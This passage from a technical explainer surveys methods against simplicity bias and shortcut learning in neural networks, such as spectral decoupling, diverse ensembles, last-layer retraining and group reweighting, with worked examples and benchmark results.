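To see what this changes, let *α* list the remaining errors on the training examples and *Yŷ* list their scores in the correct direction. In the kernel approximation, the scores at the end of training are

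- with weight decay: *Yŷ* = (1/*λ*) *US*²*U*ᵀ*α*
- with spectral decoupling: *Yŷ* = (1/*λ*) *α*

The matrix *US*²*U*ᵀ mixes the examples and gives strong features more influence, which is how one feature keeps the network from learning another. Under spectral decoupling this matrix cancels out, so each example's score depends only on its own error. The error for a score of *m* is 1/(1 + e^*m*), so every example ends at the score where 1/(1 + e^*m*) = *λm*. With *λ* = 0.01, that score is about 3.4. The network's response to a feature then doesn't depend on how strong the other features are, so the derivative that defines gradient starvation is zero.

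This derivation treats the features as separate directions, so it doesn't cover two features that always occur in the same proportion. In the earlier example with a strong feature *y* and a weak feature 0.5*y*, the penalty limits the total score but not each feature's share of it. A one-layer network still ends with contributions in a ratio of 4 to 1. In the two-layer network with starting effective weights of 0.01, training stops at a ratio of about 36 to 1, a small improvement on the 45 to 1 that the network reaches when the strong feature contributes 5.

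Spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary between the two crescents. Pezeshki and colleagues also tested it on coloured digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They gave a quarter of the images the wrong label, so a network that used only the digit could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 90% of one set of training images and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test images.

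| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation requires a record of which set each training image came from, because it trains the network to use rules that work equally well in both sets. Spectral decoupling did as well without that information, but it did not stop the network from using colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colours, accuracy fell to 9.4% with both ordinary training and spectral decoupling. But the network trained with spectral decoupling was less confident about colour, so the digit could outweigh it when both were present.

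In a test on CelebA photographs, networks had to recognise blond hair, and only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.4%, which is the accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender that the network handled worst. A variant of spectral decoupling that pulls scores towards a chosen target instead of zero raised this to 83.2%, with its four settings tuned by the researchers.

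Much of that gain may reflect how well they had tuned ordinary training. When Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method on the same task, ordinary training reached 72.8% and spectral decoupling 81.4%. Puli and colleagues class spectral decoupling as one of their margin control losses, which encourage the network to give every example a similar score. Another adds *λ* log(1 + *f*(*x*)²), where *f*(*x*) is the score. A third behaves like cross-entropy until *m*, the score in the correct direction, reaches a threshold *u*. Above *u*, it replaces *m* with 2*u* − *m*, so any further rise in *m* increases the loss.

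The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. The first figure in each cell comes from networks whose settings the researchers chose using group labels, which record each validation example's combination of label and misleading feature. The second comes from networks whose settings they chose without group labels. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, and the misleading feature is whether a comment mentions certain demographic groups. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong.

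| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |

Margin control outperformed ordinary training in every case and took no longer. A method that trains without group labels can still depend on them for tuning. On CelebA, tuning with group labels improved spectral decoupling's result by 11 percentage points.

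In all three datasets, the misleading feature indicates the wrong label for some examples. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) tested spectral decoupling on data without such exceptions. They extended the digit-and-vehicle images to collages of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Each block indicated the label. Networks trained with spectral decoupling reached 99.1% accuracy from the handwritten digit and about 50%, or chance, from each of the other blocks. The uniform-score argument predicts this failure, because a network can give every collage the same score using the digit alone.

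Changing the optimiser doesn't require extra information either. *To Use or not to Use Muon* reports a theorem about deep linear networks trained with squared error from small starting weights. In that setting, gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, starting with the strongest. An idealised version of Muon learns them all at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish first. However, in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, David Yunis trained a network on MNIST-CIFAR with Muon, and the network still did not use the vehicle. This may be because, with two labels, a linear network with one output has only one component to learn, which can contain the two features in any proportions, so learning components at equal speeds would not help the weaker feature.

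### Training models that have to differ

Ordinary ensembles don't help when one feature is much simpler, because every member learns it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, instead remove what the first network used before training the second. Their method works as follows:

1. Convert each image into 2,048 numbers with a pretrained ResNet-50, and train a network with one hidden layer on those numbers.
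2. Find the few input directions that account for most of that network's first-layer weights.
3. Remove those directions from every input. If the matrix *P* keeps only them, *x* becomes *x* − *Px*.
4. Train a second network from scratch on the reduced inputs.
5. Average the scores of the two networks.

Suppose the inputs are (3, 1) for red squares and (−3, −1) for green circles, where the first coordinate is colour and the second is shape. If the first network uses only colour, its direction is (1, 0). Removing that direction from the inputs leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the second network has to use shape. But if the first network weights the features in proportion to their size, its direction is (3, 1). Both inputs lie along that direction, so removing it reduces both to (0, 0), and the second network can't tell them apart. The method therefore works best when the first network neglects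 one feature almost completely.

Morwani and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, the first network depends only on the linear feature and the second only on the other features. The result holds when only one feature is linear, the features are independent once the label is known, and training converges as their theory requires.

In practice, the networks depended heavily on a few directions. One network had 99.7% accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR. When the researchers combined one image's component along a single direction with the rest of another image, the network gave the first image's label 94.2% of the time. Among images with the same label, the scores of two independently trained networks had a correlation of 0.998, which fell to 0.787 when the second network was trained after the projection.

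The effect was weaker on Waterbirds, where the correlation fell only from 0.997 to 0.938. The less accurate network was right on 14.5% of the examples that the more accurate one got wrong, compared with 2.9% for independent networks. Averaging the two networks' scores also made the predictions more resistant to random noise. These tests show that the networks differ, but not that the second one uses the bird or the vehicle, because none of them puts the two features in conflict.

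Teney and colleagues train all their models at once and add a penalty for similarity between them. The gradient of a model's score with respect to its input shows which parts of the input the score depends on. The penalty is the sum, over every pair of models and every training example, of the dot product of the two models' gradients. This dot product is 1 for two colour-only models with gradients of (1, 0), and 0 for a colour-only model and a shape-only model.

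For each block of the collages, the table shows the accuracy of the best model in the set when only that block matches the label. The first row shows the accuracy the same small network can reach when only one block is informative during training.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One informative block | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
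| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

This is strong evidence that networks can learn the neglected features even when the training data contains no exceptions. Most of the models used just one block each. The gains were much smaller on photographs of people doing things in unusual places, such as climbing ice instead of rock. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%, and spectral decoupling reached 67.0%.

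### Disagreement on unlabelled images

Differences between models matter most on images where the features conflict. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduces a method called D-BAT that uses unlabelled images from outside the training distribution. After training one model normally, it trains a second to minimise

classification loss on labelled images + *α* × penalty for agreeing with the first model on unlabelled images

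where *α* now sets the strength of the penalty. If the two models give label A probabilities of *p* and *q*, a suitable penalty is −log(*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*), which is smallest when they confidently disagree.

Suppose the labelled images are red squares (class A) and green circles (class B), and the unlabelled images are red circles and green squares. If the first model uses colour, it labels the red circles A and the green squares B. The second model can reduce the penalty by giving these images the opposite labels, and if it uses shape, it can do so while still classifying the labelled images correctly.

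The method's success depends on the choice of unlabelled images. If they show only red squares and green circles, like the training set, any disagreement means at least one model is wrong, so the penalty conflicts with the classification loss. If they show unfamiliar objects, the models can disagree about them without either having learned shape.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduces DivDis, which first learns several classifiers that fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. It then uses a few labels from that setting to select one. The method helps only when developers can collect images from the new setting in advance, an objection that Yunis also raises against methods based on disagreement.

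### Blocking the digit in MNIST-CIFAR

Yunis developed a method that doesn't need such images. It resembles the projection method of Morwani and colleagues but applies to every weight matrix in the network. After training a four-layer network on MNIST-CIFAR, it records the three strongest input directions of each matrix. It then trains a new network from random weights, removing those directions from the weights and from each gradient step:

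new gradient = gradient × (*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

where the columns of *V* are the recorded directions and *I* is the identity matrix. Each round adds more directions to the list.

In the first round, swapping only the 0s and 1s caused errors on almost every image, while swapping only the cars and trucks had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of images. These later networks relied mainly on the vehicle, but they were also less accurate on ordinary test images. Networks in the middle rounds used finer and finer details of the digits, and the vehicle became useful only after the method had blocked most of the information about the digit.

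The method shows that this kind of network can learn the vehicle when it cannot use the digit in its usual ways, but it does not recover the vehicle from the original network. A probe on the combined middle layers of five early-round networks identified the vehicle with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for five late-round networks. The late figure has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the difference is weak evidence that the later networks represented the vehicle better.

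Blocking directions was also less successful in larger networks. Yunis trained sets of ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images, then trained a linear classifier on their combined activations to recognise the 100 categories of another dataset. Accuracy was 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 30.4% with blocked directions, and 35.7% when training directly penalised similarity between the networks' activations. The blocked networks may have been no more varied because a permuted copy of an old feature can count as a new direction.

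That penalty did not help small language models trained on children's stories and tested on a simplified version of Wikipedia. The models' activations became less alike, but their predictions apparently did not. A measure of internal difference can therefore improve without the models starting to use a neglected feature.

### Retraining the last layer

An approach that takes less computation keeps a trained network and replaces only its last layer. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a version that trains the new layer on data in which every combination of label and misleading feature is equally common. Since colour no longer predicts the label in such data, the new layer has to use the shape information in the existing activations. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) describes this as one of several methods that reduce the need for group labels in training but still use them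 in validation data.

Retraining the last layer can succeed only if the earlier layers have preserved the neglected feature. Suppose the last hidden layer represents shape as +0.3 or −0.3, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. A new last layer could then identify shape with 99.9% accuracy. If training had reduced the signal to ±0.1 but left the noise unchanged, the best possible accuracy would be 84%. If the earlier layers had never computed shape from the pixels, a new last layer could not recover it.

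Recovery has been good in some experiments and poor in others. Retraining the last layer greatly improved Vasudeva and colleagues' networks, which had relied mostly on the digit. But the digit contradicted the label in 5% of their training images, so learning about vehicles in the earlier layers would have helped the networks fit those images.

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment, where the digit always matched the label, a newly trained last layer was only about half as accurate on the photographs as a network trained on them alone. The two experiments differ in their networks and number of categories, so the exceptions may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, retraining the last layer seems least reliable for recovering the neglected feature when either feature alone is enough to predict the label. Hermann and Lampinen found that training can make a perfectly predictive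 shape harder to decode than it was in the untrained network, which supports this conclusion.

Zheng and colleagues also retrain the last layer, but without group labels. Their method collects held-out images that have different true labels but receive the same label from the network. For example, the network may classify both water birds and land birds as water birds because they are on water. The method learns which part of the activations these images share, then trains the last layer to classify the images correctly while making that shared part a poor predictor.

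This method requires held-out images that the network gets wrong. If those images contain only red squares and green circles, a colour-only network makes no mistakes, so the method cannot identify colour as the shortcut. Just Train Twice has the same difficulty, because it trains a second network with extra weight on the first network's errors, and here there are none.

### Adding examples in which the features conflict

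When a colour-only network is trained on correctly labelled red circles and green squares, it makes errors that it can reduce by using shape. The number of these conflicting examples needed depends partly on how much stronger colour is than shape. For a linear model, if shape always predicts the correct label, the trade-off between strength and predictivity described earlier gives the share of conflicting examples needed for shape to outweigh colour.

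| Strength of colour relative to shape | Conflicting examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 45% |

Other models and tasks can need far fewer such examples. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels made the agent pursue it much more often, and Lovering and colleagues' network needed only 0.1% when the two features were equally easy. But networks trained on photographs with a predictive pixel had not fully recovered when 30% of the images lacked the pixel. Even a large number of such examples may not be enough. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA, or 1,387 images, yet the ordinary network in *Gradient Starvation* had a worst-group accuracy of only 40.4%.

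Group labels help a developer make better use of a few exceptions. One method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), trains the network to reduce its loss on the group where that loss is highest. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8% on the same task, compared with 83.2% for spectral decoupling. Both methods had an average accuracy of about 92%, slightly below the 94.6% of ordinary training.

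Developers can also give rare groups more weight or discard examples from common ones. The two methods can give different results because, as Puli and colleagues point out, weighting leads to the same maximum-margin solution as ordinary training. In the earlier example of a geometric skew, 990 training examples had the usual background, about ten of them hard to classify, and ten easy examples had the opposite background. Counting each of the ten opposite-background examples 99 times changes how quickly the network learns, but it doesn't change the smallest network weights that give every example a score of at least 1, so the final classifier still uses the background.

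Keeping only ten of the 990 usual examples can change the solution. There is a 90% chance that none of the ten is hard, in which case the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. But this leaves only 20 examples for learning everything else, so a network with many inputs is more likely to memorise noise. Weighting the examples can still help if training stops before the network fits all of them.

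Both approaches work only for features that someone has identified. Balancing hair colour and gender, for example, does nothing about a shortcut based on lighting. Zheng and colleagues add that group labels may not capture subtler shortcuts, such as a dependence on particular pixels.

### Choosing between the models

Training a model to use the second feature does not show that this feature should be preferred. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows. They argue that following the arrows is harmless as long as the network also learns chess. But if an arrow later points to a bad move, a network that has learned both rules still needs a way to choose between them.

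Choosing a model by its accuracy on held-out data can lead to the wrong choice. In the coloured-digit experiment, the network trained with spectral decoupling correctly classified 70% of the training images, whereas colour alone matches the label in 80% to 90% of them. Someone who had only such images would have reason to reject this network, although it did far better after the shift. Pezeshki and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning every method on the test environment, which they acknowledge is not generally possible.

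Without group labels, Puli and colleagues selected models by the average of their validation accuracies on each label. This could work because some validation examples contradicted the misleading feature, so a model that relied on the correct feature could score higher. But when both features are always right, a perfect colour-only model and a perfect shape-only model have the same validation accuracy.

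Teney and colleagues choose between models after training, and accept that this requires extra information. That information can come from a small labelled set from the new setting, or from an expert who looks at which parts of the image each model uses. They report results for the best possible choice, the most accurate model on each test set. To check that these results were not just luck, they selected a model on art paintings and tested it on a separate collection of photographs. Its AUC for recognising horses and people was 0.797, compared with 0.746 for a model selected the same way from those trained ordinarily. The selection still used labelled paintings, a style absent from the training data.

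A few labels may be enough when there are only two candidate models, one using only colour and the other only shape, and one of them is always right. A single labelled image in which colour and shape conflict, such as a red circle, then shows which model is right, but such images can be hard to find. If colour matches the label in only 10% of new images, the first randomly chosen image has a 90% chance of showing a conflict. If colour matches in 90%, it takes 29 random images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
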